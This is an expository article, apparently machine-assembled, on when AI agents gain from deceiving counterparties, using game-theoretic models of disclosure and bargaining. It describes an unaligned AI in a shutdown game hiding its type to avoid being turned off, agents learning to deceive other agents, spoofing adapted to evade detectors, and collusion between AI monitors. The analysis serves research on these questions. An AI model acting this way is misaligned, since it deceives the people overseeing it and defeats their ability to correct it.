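# Deception incentives among AI agents whose objectives are only partly observable

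## Hidden objectives, deception and the case for disclosure

AI agents are software systems that compare offers, negotiate and place orders on someone's behalf with little supervision. The developer, user or firm an agent acts for is its principal, and the other agents whose choices affect the outcome are its counterparties. An agent's objective is what it is trying to achieve. A counterparty can usually observe this objective only in part and has to infer it from the agent's offers and messages. If the counterparty infers wrongly, the agent may gain. Researchers studying deception incentives examine when and how much an agent can gain this way, and whether disclosing its objective to the counterparty would remove the gain.

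For example, two purchasing agents, A and B, might place a joint order on behalf of two hospitals. The order earns a discount of 100, and the agents have to agree on how to divide it and on a delivery date. A's principal does not care about the date. B's principal needs the early one and would give up as much as 40 for it. If B knows what A's principal wants, it has no reason to pay for the date, and the two might split the discount evenly. If B instead believes that A's principal needs the late date because its storeroom is full, B offers 20 of its share in return for early delivery. A appears to make a concession but gives up nothing, and the split becomes 70 to 30 because of B's false belief.

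An agent can learn to deceive without anyone programming it to. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, point to a negotiation agent that learnt to deceive by playing against itself. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports more recent experiments in which agents built on language models induced false beliefs in other agents and benefited at their expense.

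### Games, payoffs and types

Game theory is the mathematics of situations like this one. A game lists the agents, the actions each can take, and a payoff for each agent for every combination of actions. The payoff is a material quantity, such as money saved.

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B have agreed on their joint order, and each can keep to it (cooperate) or secretly take a side deal from the supplier (defect). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

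| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore gives A one unit more whatever B does, and the same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, and the only one here is for both to defect. The efficient outcome, meaning the one with the highest total payoff, is mutual cooperation, with a total of 6. The total is 4 when one agent defects and 2 when both do, so the agents reach the lowest total even though each has chosen sensibly.

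*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a prisoner's dilemma by the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values. An agent does best by defecting alone, next best when both cooperate, worse when both defect, and worst by cooperating while the other defects. The paper compares outcomes by Pareto dominance, a weaker standard than total payoff. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it leaves no agent worse off and at least one better off. Mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection by this standard too.

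So far each agent's objective has been its own payoff, but an agent can have a different objective. B's principal may value its relations with the other hospital, and may have built B to count a loss of 2 whenever it defects on a counterparty that cooperated. B then values exploiting a cooperator at 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it gets from cooperating. Against a defector, B still prefers the 1 it gets from defecting to the 0 it would get from cooperating. B's best action is therefore to do whatever A does. Game theorists call an agent's private characteristics its type, and the objective is the part of the type that matters most for deception about aims.

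Now suppose A cares only about its own payoff. If B knows this, it expects A to defect, so it defects as well, and A gets 1. If B believes A is an agent like itself, B may cooperate, in which case A defects and gets 4. A then gains 3 from B's mistake. The incentive to deceive is this difference between the agent's payoff when the counterparty acts on the false belief and its payoff when the counterparty acts on the true one. The incentive would be zero if B also cared only about its own payoff, because B would then defect whatever it believed about A.

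### What counts as deception

In ordinary usage, to deceive someone is to cause them, on purpose, to believe something false that one does not believe oneself. Applying this to software requires some account of what it is for a program to believe or intend anything. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the account that Ward and co-authors developed for structural causal games, which are games drawn as diagrams of which variables influence which. It refers only to behaviour:

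- An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false.
- An agent *intends* to cause an outcome if the outcome is reason enough for its choice. Had the outcome been certain anyway, the agent would have been content to choose differently.
- An agent S *deceives* an agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the statement and it is false, and S does not believe it.

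A small war game illustrates the definition. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only it knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target sees this action before deciding whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 by defending, whereas an honest retreat would provoke an attack and leave it with 1.

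All the conditions hold when the signaller is weak. The target acts as though it had seen a strong signaller and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one, so it has a false belief. The signaller defends to prevent the attack, since a weak signaller would retreat and get a payoff of 3 if the target could not attack. The signaller also does not believe that it is strong. The target has made no mistake in reasoning, because holding back from a defender gives it an average payoff of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for attacking. A rational counterparty that knows how the game works can still be deceived one time in ten.

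An error is not deception under this test. If A passes on a wrong delivery date and acts on that date itself, it misinforms B without deceiving it. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes deception from hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce unfounded statements. The model does not benefit from what the listener does in response to a hallucination. The paper defines deception as a signal that gives the receiver a belief at odds with the sender's, where the receiver's reasonable response to that belief benefits the sender. This definition does not refer to intention.

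Whether ambiguity counts as deception can depend on whether the definition includes intention. Ward and colleagues describe an AI system that is rewarded for accurately predicting whether a diamond is in a vault. It reports in coordinates too precise for the human operator to understand, so the operator learns nothing. Under their 2022 definition, which does not mention intention, the system has an incentive to deceive as a side effect of pursuing accuracy. Under the later definition, which does include intention, it does not deceive, because its reward does not depend on what the operator decides. The later definition is more useful for studying incentives, because an agent can profit from a false belief only if the belief changes what the counterparty does.

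Silence is harder to classify as deception. An agent that declines to state its objective leaves the counterparty with its earlier assumption. If that assumption is wrong and the agent kept quiet to exploit it, the conditions for deception hold. If the counterparty knows it is uncertain about the objective and hedges, it has no false belief to exploit. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) sets a broader standard. Roughly, a message is deceptive if the sender had another available that would have left the receiver's beliefs nearer the truth, so a partial truth is deceptive whenever the sender could have told the whole truth.

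Sobel also distinguishes deception from lying, which is saying what one believes to be false. A seller's inflated claims are lies, but they deceive nobody if every buyer discounts them. Conversely, a true statement can mislead. He reserves "bluff" for deception that benefits the sender, as when the purchasing agent pretends to have a full storeroom. A more descriptive term is strategic misrepresentation, which means inducing a false belief in a counterparty because it will then choose in a way that benefits the deceiver.

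Ward and colleagues detect an incentive of this kind by comparing the game with a second game that differs only in that the target can see the variable in question. Their running example is a shutdown game between an AI system and a human. The system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and only the system knows which. It chooses whether to help, and the human then chooses whether to shut it down. An aligned system gets 1 for helping and −1 for not helping, and an unaligned system gets the reverse. Either kind also gets 10 for staying on and −10 for being shut down. The human gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or leaving an aligned one on, and −1 otherwise.

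In this equilibrium, the system always helps, so the human never shuts it down. An unaligned system earns −1 + 10 = 9. If the human could see its type, they would shut it down whatever it did, and it could earn at most 1 − 10 = −9, which is 18 less than it earns when its type is hidden.

Ward and colleagues also prove that if a target observes a variable whenever it makes a decision, no agent has an incentive to signal that variable to it. By their definition, any incentive to deceive includes an incentive to signal, so no agent has an incentive to deceive the target about that variable either. The proof follows almost directly from the definition, because the comparison game is then the original game. The result is the simplest case for disclosure, since an agent cannot gain by misrepresenting what the target already sees.

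### What a counterparty may not know

Agents hide more than their objectives from one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the broadest survey of the problem. It lists information asymmetries, which are differences in what agents know that bear on a joint action, among seven factors that can lead groups of AI agents to fail. Its first example is George Akerlof's used-car market. The seller of a good car would like to reveal its condition, but the buyer cannot take the seller's word for it, so a sale that would have suited both may fall through. Even when a sale goes ahead, the parties spend effort on deceiving, detecting deception, and proving their claims, for instance by hiring an inspector.

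Much of the literature on AI deception concerns systems that deceive people. Hammond and colleagues argue that the same incentives apply between AI agents acting for different people, and that differences in model size and training data may make it easier for one model to deceive another. They cite a trading agent, trained only to maximise profit, that learnt to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled other traders about market conditions. In a second experiment, spoofing, in which a trader places orders that it does not mean to fill, could be adapted to evade increasingly good detectors, though this made it somewhat less effective. Both experiments used fairly simple agents in simulated markets, and the report describes deception between AI agents as under-explored. Its more general point, which does not depend on these experiments, is that more capable AI will not necessarily prevent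 failures that come from the agents' incentives, such as a deal that fails because neither side knows what it is worth to the other.

A counterparty may be ignorant of four things about an agent. The first is its objective, such as whether A's principal cares about the delivery date or whether the system in the shutdown game is aligned. The second is the facts the agent holds, such as a rival supplier's quote or the condition of the used car. The third is the agent's abilities. The signaller in the war game hides whether it is strong, and a purchasing agent may hide that it could fill the whole order elsewhere. The fourth is what the agent intends to do. A spoofing trader misrepresents its intentions, and B needs to know A's intentions to judge whether A will keep to the joint order.

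The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, which describes work the foundation would like to fund, uses two broader categories. Structural uncertainty concerns private information, and strategic uncertainty concerns what agents will do. The intended action falls under strategic uncertainty, and the other three fall under structural uncertainty. All four can vary independently. For example, B may be certain that A is trying to save money but not know whether A has a cheaper quote.

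### The argument for showing objectives

The proposal to disclose objectives has an obvious appeal. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if B sees that A cares only about its own payoff, B defects, and the 3 that A stood to gain from B's mistake is gone. If A instead has an objective like B's, and each can see the other's, they can both cooperate and earn 3 each, where mutual suspicion would have left them with 1. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

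1. The objective is what an agent would misrepresent.
2. Agents will reveal their objectives, or someone can make them do so.
3. What the counterparty sees is accurate, and no agent can fake it.
4. Agents that see one another's objectives play better than agents that do not.

If all of these premises hold, disclosure removes the gain from deception and moves the agents towards the efficient outcome. The second result does not follow from the first, because agents that can no longer deceive each other could still be stuck in mutual defection. The argument therefore needs the premise about better play.

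Several groups have proposed transparency as a remedy, though few mean disclosing objectives alone. To explain why agents might disclose willingly, Hammond and colleagues draw on an older result in economics called unravelling, in which rational agents reveal what they know because they foresee what others would infer from their silence. They also cite work by DiGiovanni and Clifton on agents that reveal private information only if guaranteed that doing so will not leave them worse off, which can create efficient equilibria that did not exist before. The accuracy of disclosures may also be easier to check for AI agents than for people or firms, because an AI agent consists of code that another machine can in principle read. Developers may also be able to back an agent's disclosures with cryptography or with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. The Cooperative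 AI Foundation invites work on agents that can verify one another's private information, and on using access to source code to control how far agents cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues offer some recent support for the claim that transparency improves play. They model programs that receive more or less information about each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain. They do not present this as good news, because the cooperation in their model stands for collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check on one another. "Better" in the fourth premise therefore has to mean better for the agents in the game, which may not be better for their principals or the public. Hammond and colleagues also note that mutual transparency between programs, despite its promise in theory,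 "has yet to find practical applications".

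## Stating or proving an objective that others cannot see

The second premise in the case for disclosure is that agents will reveal their objectives or can be made to do so. The easiest way to reveal an objective is to state it. A purchasing agent might tell a supplier that its principal will pay at most 50 for a part. Game theorists call this cheap talk, because the statement costs nothing, binds nobody and can't be checked by the supplier. An agent whose principal would pay 90 would say the same thing to get a lower price, so the supplier learns nothing from it. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, consider a seller that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They point out that if the buyer has only cheap talk, in every equilibrium the seller charges the same price as it would if the buyer said nothing. The buyer and seller have opposed interests over price, whereas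 cheap talk can convey more information when the two sides' interests partly coincide.

### Bargaining by sealed offers

A counterparty can learn more from an offer than from an announcement, because the agent has to honour the offer. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a game in which a buyer and a seller each submit one sealed offer for an object the seller owns. The object is worth c to the seller and v to the buyer, and these two values are the hidden part of the agents' objectives. In the simplest version, each agent knows only its own value and regards every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for the other. They trade only if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, at the price halfway between the two.

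If both agents offered their true values, they would trade whenever v exceeded c, which is the efficient outcome. But suppose that the seller is honest and the buyer's value is 0.9. A bid of b succeeds with probability b. The sellers it succeeds against have an average cost of b/2, so the average price is 3b/4, and the buyer expects to gain b(0.9 − 3b/4). An honest bid of 0.9 yields about 0.20, while a bid of 0.6 yields 0.27. The buyer therefore understates its value. The seller has the same reason to overstate its cost, and each then has to allow for the other's exaggeration. In one equilibrium, the offers are:

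- buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12
- seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

To check the buyer's side, note that the seller's asks now spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12, so a bid of b succeeds with probability 3(b − 1/4)/2. When it succeeds, the average price is 3b/4 + 1/16. The buyer's expected gain is the probability of success times (v − average price), and it is greatest at b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller's calculation mirrors this one. Buyers with values below 1/4 and sellers with costs above 3/4 never trade, so their exact offers do not matter.

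The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.5 and the seller's cost is 0.3. The buyer bids 0.417 and the seller asks 0.45, so they lose a trade that would have gained them 0.2 in total. A worthwhile trade exists half the time, but the agents trade with probability 9/32, so 7 in 16 of the worthwhile trades fail. Because the failed trades are the less valuable ones, the agents still realise about 84% of the possible gains. They gain 1/2 on average when they trade, which makes the expected gain 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile trade went through.

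This loss can occur even when nobody is fooled. A seller that knows the equilibrium and later sees a bid of 0.417 can work out that the buyer's value was 0.5. In Sobel's terms, the buyer has misstated its value without deceiving anyone. After the failed trade above, both agents could work out that they had missed a gain of 0.2, and they would want to try again. But if they had expected a second attempt, they would have had less reason to make good offers in the first. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* analyses bargaining that takes time. In its equilibrium, the agents reveal their information gradually, and sooner if they lose more from delay.

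The 84% figure is also a favourable case, because the same game has many other equilibria. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of them, with efficiency ranging from the best attainable down to zero. In one equilibrium with zero efficiency, every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks 1, so no trade takes place, and neither side can gain by changing its offer alone. In another, both sides treat 0.5 as the only possible price, and agents that would lose at that price make offers that cannot succeed. This equilibrium realises 75% of the gains. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which human subjects captured a large part of the gains and behaved broadly as the equilibrium with the two formulas above predicts.

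### Why no bargaining rule recovers every trade

A different set of rules might seem able to recover the lost trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can recover all of them, under these assumptions:

- One seller and one buyer bargain over a single indivisible object.
- Each knows its own value. The two values are independent, and each has a positive probability density over an interval.
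- The two intervals overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance whether trade is worthwhile.
- Both agents are risk-neutral, and each one's gain is the value of the object to it plus or minus the money that changes hands.
- Each agent, knowing its own value, can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining game has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that, for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, no equilibrium of any such game has higher expected gains than the one worked out above. No such game can therefore recover any of the missing 16% while the values stay hidden.

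To stop the buyer from understating its value v, the rules could charge it the seller's reported cost. The buyer's own report would then determine whether it trades but not what it pays. The seller would likewise have no reason to overstate its cost c if it received the buyer's reported value. But the buyer now pays c and the seller receives v, so an outsider has to supply the difference, which is the whole gain from the trade and averages 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough if trade is to be both efficient and voluntary.

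The impossibility of full efficiency depends on the assumption about densities. Suppose that the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with equal probability. Only the pair 1 and 3 can gain from trade, and the rule "trade at 2 if both agree" captures that gain without giving either agent a reason to lie. Honesty and efficiency may therefore not conflict when a counterparty has narrowed an objective down to a few well-separated possibilities. But full efficiency becomes impossible again if there is any positive density, however small, over the whole intervals from 1 to 4 for the seller and from 0 to 3 for the buyer.

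Economists have found other exceptions by relaxing other assumptions. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) allows the amount an agent will pay to rise with its wealth, and finds that efficient trade is possible if private information does not affect the agents' utility too strongly. It also reviews earlier work showing that the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Efficient trade can also be possible if the expected gains are large and an uninformed third party can cover any imbalance in the payments. None of this is much help to two agents who can deal only with each other and have no such third party.

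Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof relies on the revelation principle, which seems to contradict their theorem. According to this principle, for any equilibrium of any bargaining game there is an equivalent arrangement in which honesty is an equilibrium. Each agent confidentially reports its value to a coordinator, which works out what an agent with that value would have done in the original game and carries out the result. If an agent could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as though it had a different value, so the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

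This makes the agents honest but does not recover the lost trades. For the sealed-offer game, the equivalent coordinator transfers the object only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, at a price of (v + c + 0.5)/3. The buyer with a value of 0.5 and the seller with a cost of 0.3 now both tell the truth but still do not trade. Their honesty depends on the coordinator keeping to its rule. If it instead transferred the object whenever v exceeded c, at the midpoint of the two reports, the agents would go back to misstating their values. Hammond and colleagues suggest that more powerful AI agents might overcome the computational limits that have kept the revelation principle from wider practical use. Such agents would have less reason to lie, but they would still lose the same trades.

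Both results assume that agents play an equilibrium, which people facing an unfamiliar game often fail to do. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, replaces this assumption with a model in which each trader responds to a simplified picture of the other. He finds that rules that make honesty each trader's best choice still cannot achieve full efficiency, but that the revelation principle no longer holds. Traders who reason one step ahead expect too much from the other side, bargain too hard, and lose far more than in equilibrium. Those who reason two steps ahead expect too little and bargain less hard. In the sealed-offer game, where they have reason to misstate their values, they gain more than under any rule that makes them honest.

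### Evidence that an agent can withhold but not forge

An agent may be able to prove something about its objective instead of just asserting it. In the standard model of verifiable disclosure, an agent can make any true statement about its type, however vague. A buyer with a value of 0.5 can prove that value, prove that it lies between 0.4 and 0.8, or say nothing. It cannot prove that its value is 0.2. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that unravelling can then lead agents to reveal their types fully.

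Suppose that A's objective gives some weight to B's payoff. The weight is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with equal probability, and A can prove it at no cost. B decides how much to put into a joint order and contributes an amount equal to the weight it expects. Whatever its own weight, A wants B to contribute as much as possible. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If A stayed silent whatever its weight, B would expect the average, 0.5. An A with weight 1 can get 1 by proving its weight, so it does.
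2. Silence now means one of the other four weights, which average 0.375. An A with weight 0.75 therefore proves its weight too.
3. The three remaining weights average 0.25, so an A with weight 0.5 does better by proving its weight.
4. The two remaining weights average 0.125, so an A with weight 0.25 also discloses.
5. Only an A with weight 0 has nothing to gain from disclosure. B therefore reads silence as a weight of 0.

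B learns A's weight in every case, although nobody has forced A to disclose it. Agents with middling weights would have preferred that everyone stay silent rather than everyone disclose, or at least would not have objected to silence, but each discloses to avoid being mistaken for an agent with a worse weight.

The argument needs every one of its assumptions. Ali and colleagues list three familiar obstacles from earlier work, and the same example shows how each one operates:

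- Disclosure may be costly. If proof costs 0.2, an A with weight 0.25 is left with 0.05 after proving its weight. There is then an equilibrium in which it stays silent along with the A of weight 0, and both receive 0.125.
- B may doubt whether A has any evidence. Suppose that half of all agents, whatever their weight, cannot prove anything. Some silent agents then have good objectives, and in equilibrium B contributes about 0.39 to a silent agent. Agents with weights of 0 and 0.25 hide among those that have no proof.
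- B may be naive. If B draws no conclusion from silence, it contributes 0.5 to any silent agent, and agents with weights below 0.5 gain by keeping quiet.

Unravelling also depends on B being able to respond to every small improvement in its beliefs, but often a counterparty can only accept or refuse. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, note that a high-quality seller may not mind being grouped with some worse ones as long as the buyer still buys. Because the seller can always prove its quality, it never does worse than it would if the buyer knew everything, and it can often do better.

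Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, work through a case with three possible responses. A product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the seller knows it. The buyer buys nothing if it expects a quality below 1/2, the product alone between 1/2 and 3/4, and a bundle with an add-on above 3/4. Suppose that the seller earns 0.5 from the product and 1 from the bundle. If it always proved the exact quality, it would make each kind of sale a quarter of the time and earn 0.375 on average. In the seller's best equilibrium, it does this instead:

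| True quality | What the buyer learns | Average quality in the group | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | Quality is in this range | 1/8 | None |
| 5/16 to 11/16 | Quality is in this range | 1/2 | Product |
| 1/4 to 5/16, or 11/16 to 1 | Quality is in one of these two ranges | 3/4 | Bundle |

The seller now earns 0.5625 on average, 50% more than under full disclosure. A product of quality 0.3 sells with the add-on, although a buyer that knew its quality would not have bought it. Every statement the seller makes is true, and the buyer knows the average quality of each group, so its estimates are correct on average. The seller still deceives under Sobel's broader standard, because it could have told the whole truth. No seller in the middle group gains by proving its quality, because even the best of them, at 11/16, is below the 3/4 needed to sell the bundle. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium,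 and other equilibria give every level of profit in between, so the theory does not predict how much the buyer will learn.

Full disclosure may be an equilibrium only because the receiver interprets silence in an odd way. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) describes a centrist politician who knows whether circumstances favour a left-wing or a right-wing challenger, each with probability 1/2. A voter gets 1 from the right challenger, 0 from the wrong one and 0.9 from re-electing the centrist. If the politician says nothing and the voter still thinks both cases equally likely, the voter re-elects the centrist. If the voter learns the truth, the centrist loses. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium only if the voter treats silence as strong evidence for one particular side, even though the politician has the same reason to stay silent in both cases. Gieczewski and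 Titova propose ruling out such equilibria whenever a group of types could announce a joint deviation that the receiver would understand and from which all of them would gain. In this example, the only equilibrium left is the one in which the politician stays silent in both cases.

In 2014, Jeanne Hagenbach, Frédéric Koessler and Eduardo Perez-Richet gave general conditions for full disclosure in games where several players share evidence and then act. Each type must be able to prove what it is, and each vague message must have a worst-case type. The worst-case type is one of the types that could have sent the message, and none of the others would gain by being mistaken for it. If the counterparty assumes the worst-case type whenever a message is vague, no agent gains by being vague. In the unravelling example, the worst-case type for silence is the A with weight 0.

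In some sets of types, the incentives to pass for one another run in a circle, so every type is one that another would like to pass for. Suppose that a purchasing agent's principal needs either early delivery or a long warranty, and the supplier charges extra for whichever it thinks the principal needs. Each kind of agent would then like to pass for the other. If the supplier takes silence to mean "early delivery", the agent that needs the warranty avoids the charge by keeping quiet, and if it takes silence to mean "warranty", the other agent does. Ali and colleagues give a similar numerical example. Half the types earn 0 if the receiver knows them and 0.5 if it takes them for the other half. The other half earn 0.5 if known and 1 if taken for the first half. However the receiver responds to silence, at least one half gains by staying silent, so full disclosure cannot be an equilibrium. Such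 circles seem likely to be common among objectives, because agents often want different things without one being better or worse than another.

### When disclosure costs an agent its share

In the unravelling example, an agent with a good objective gains when B sees it, but a buyer in a negotiation often loses when the seller sees how much it values the object. Suppose that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the object costs the seller nothing, and the seller makes the only offer. A seller that cannot see this value earns p(1 − p) on average from a price of p, so it charges 0.5. A seller that sees the value charges exactly that amount and takes the whole surplus.

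The buyer can also prove something in between. It might prove only that its value lies between 0.5 and 1, or between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on, with each band half as wide as the one above it. Within each band the seller does best by charging the lowest value in the band, because a higher price would lose too many sales. If a buyer departs from this pattern, the seller assumes the highest value consistent with the buyer's evidence, so no buyer gains by departing from it. The average gains are:

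| What the seller learns | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| The exact value | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| The band | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| Whatever is best for the buyer | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The buyer never lies in any of these cases, and the seller believes only what its evidence supports. Full disclosure makes the outcome efficient but leaves the buyer with nothing. Disclosing the band is just as efficient and leaves both sides better off than silence. Who gains therefore depends on how much the seller learns and who makes the offer, not on whether the buyer is honest.

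Ali and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. They compare voluntary disclosure with information design, in which someone commits in advance to a rule for what the receiver will learn. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The agent never strictly gains by revealing its type completely.
- Every message has a worst-case type. In the pricing example, this is the highest value consistent with the buyer's evidence.
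- Types vary continuously, and the receiver's best payoff and best responses satisfy certain continuity conditions.

Under these assumptions, an equilibrium of voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any pair of average payoffs that information design could produce. In the pricing example, these pairs include every division in which the buyer gets at least 0, the seller gets at least 0.25, and the total is at most 0.5. The last row of the table is therefore possible, at least approximately, and so is an equilibrium in which the buyer gets nothing and the seller gets only 0.25. No buyer gains by separating itself from a group, so the pressure to disclose that drives unravelling is missing.

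Ali and colleagues also consider a buyer that receives a vanishingly small reward for telling the whole truth. All the wasteful equilibria then disappear, because a buyer that the seller has priced out of the market would rather collect the reward. This slight preference for honesty fixes the two agents' total gain, but the buyer's gain can still be anywhere from 0 to about 0.25.

Partial disclosure helps the buyer much less when only a few types are possible. Suppose the buyer values the good at 1 or 3 with equal probability. A seller that knows nothing more charges 3, and the buyer gains nothing. If a third party could mix all the low-value buyers with half the high-value ones, the seller would be willing to charge the mixed group 1, and its high-value buyers would gain 2 each. But the high-value buyers left out would want to join, and once they do, the seller goes back to charging 3. Ali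 and colleagues show that the buyer gains nothing in any equilibrium of a game like this. The more favourable result requires many types, none of them very probable.

The same loss can occur when no money changes hands. Ali and colleagues describe a negotiation in which one side proposes a policy and the other can veto it, which leaves the policy at 0. The proposer wants the policy as high as possible. The vetoer has an ideal policy, say 0.3, and dislikes policies more the further they are from it. A proposer that knows this ideal proposes 0.6, which the vetoer likes as much as 0, so the vetoer gains nothing from the agreement. The ideal policy is the vetoer's objective, and revealing it in full is the worst the vetoer can do.

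How much an agent loses by disclosing its value depends on its bargaining power. In the sealed-offer game, the buyer and the seller each gain about 0.070 on average. If each could see the other's value, they would make every worthwhile trade and gain 0.167 between them. Either side would then be better off on average if it received more than about 42% of the total. With an even split, both would agree to disclosure if they had to decide before learning their own values, but they might not agree afterwards. A buyer with a value of 1 expects to gain 0.281 from sealed offers, where it can bid like a buyer with a lower value, but only 0.25 from an even split with both values disclosed. Every buyer with a value above about 0.85 would prefer to keep its value hidden, unless it could make disclosure conditional on how the other side's code would use the information.

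Someone might instead compel the agents to disclose. In the product and add-on case, compulsion would protect the buyer, because the seller could no longer group poor products with good ones, but in the pricing example it would transfer the buyer's whole gain to the seller. Insurance raises the same problem. If customers can prove their genetic test results, partial disclosure could make the market more efficient and benefit them. But Ali and colleagues point out that customers could also end up in an equilibrium where they have to disclose everything, and they might then be better off if nobody could disclose at all. With this danger in mind, the US Congress prohibited health insurers in 2008 from basing their contracts on genetic test results.

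## Deception between agents that know each other's objectives

The first premise in the case for disclosure is that an agent's objective is the thing it would misrepresent. To test this premise, suppose that B can see A's objective perfectly and without effort, and that A knows this. B may still not know what A knows, what A can do, or what A is about to do, and A may gain by misleading B about any of these.

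### Advice from an agent with a known bias

Suppose B has to decide how much to order, and A has seen a forecast that shows the best quantity for B, t. B regards every value of t from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If B orders y, it loses (y − t)², so it wants y to equal t. A's principal earns a rebate on B's order, so A wants B to order a little more, t + b, and loses (y − t − b)². B knows A's bias, b, exactly. A can send B any message, but B cannot check it.

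*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses games of this kind. Suppose b is 1/20. If B believed whatever A reported, A would report t + 0.05. B could foresee this and subtract 0.05, but then A would report t + 0.10, and so on without end. A's messages can still be informative if they are imprecise, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*. If B takes every message to mean one of a few broad ranges, A can exaggerate only by claiming a higher range, which may overstate t by too much to be worthwhile.

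Suppose A reports only "low", "middle" or "high", and B orders the midpoint of the range it hears. If t lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges, A must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise it would switch messages for some nearby values of t too. The order A wants at the boundary, which is the boundary plus b, must then be halfway between B's two orders. So each range is longer than the one below it by 4b, which here is 0.2. If the lowest range has length x, the other two have lengths x + 0.2 and x + 0.4. The three lengths add up to 1, so x is 2/15.

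| A's message | True quantity t | B's order |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 2/15 | 1/15 |
| Middle | 2/15 to 7/15 | 3/10 |
| High | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 |

For example, if t is 0.4, A wants an order of 0.45. Saying "middle" gets it 0.30 and saying "high" gets it 0.73, so it says "middle", which is true. A fourth range is impossible because the four lengths would add up to more than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

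The same calculation for other biases shows how quickly A's messages become less informative as the bias grows. B's average squared error is 1/12 if it hears nothing, and the last column gives the share of this error that A's messages remove in the most informative equilibrium.

| Known bias b | Most messages that carry different meanings | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 96% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 81% |
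| 1/10 | 2 | 63% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0% |

With a bias of 1/4 or more, A has only one message, so B learns nothing even though it knows exactly what A wants. With a smaller bias, there is always also an equilibrium in which B ignores A and A has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium implausible when the two sides share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie.

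A's freedom to exaggerate leaves both agents worse off. If A could persuade B that t was 0.05 higher than it is, A would reduce its own loss by 0.0025. Because B knows that A would do this, they end up with three vague messages, and each loses about 0.016 more on average than if A always told the whole truth and B believed it. Sobel notes that in a broad class of these games, both sides would prefer full honesty if they had to choose before A learnt the facts. But A chooses its message after learning them, and B's knowledge of the bias doesn't change that.

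People convey more information than this theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports laboratory tests of the model. Subjects conveyed less information when their interests diverged, as predicted, and their average payoffs were close to those of the most informative equilibrium, but senders' messages were consistently more informative than the model predicts. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which subjects who could talk gained more than Myerson and Satterthwaite's upper bound allows, and suggest that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. The theory gives no reason to expect such honesty from an agent that lies whenever it benefits from lying.

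### Bluffing when everyone wants to win

Poker players know each other's objectives and still bluff. Kuhn poker reduces the game to two players and three cards (a jack, a queen and a king). Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player can check (pass) or bet another chip. If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. A player facing a bet either folds and loses the pot or calls by matching the bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

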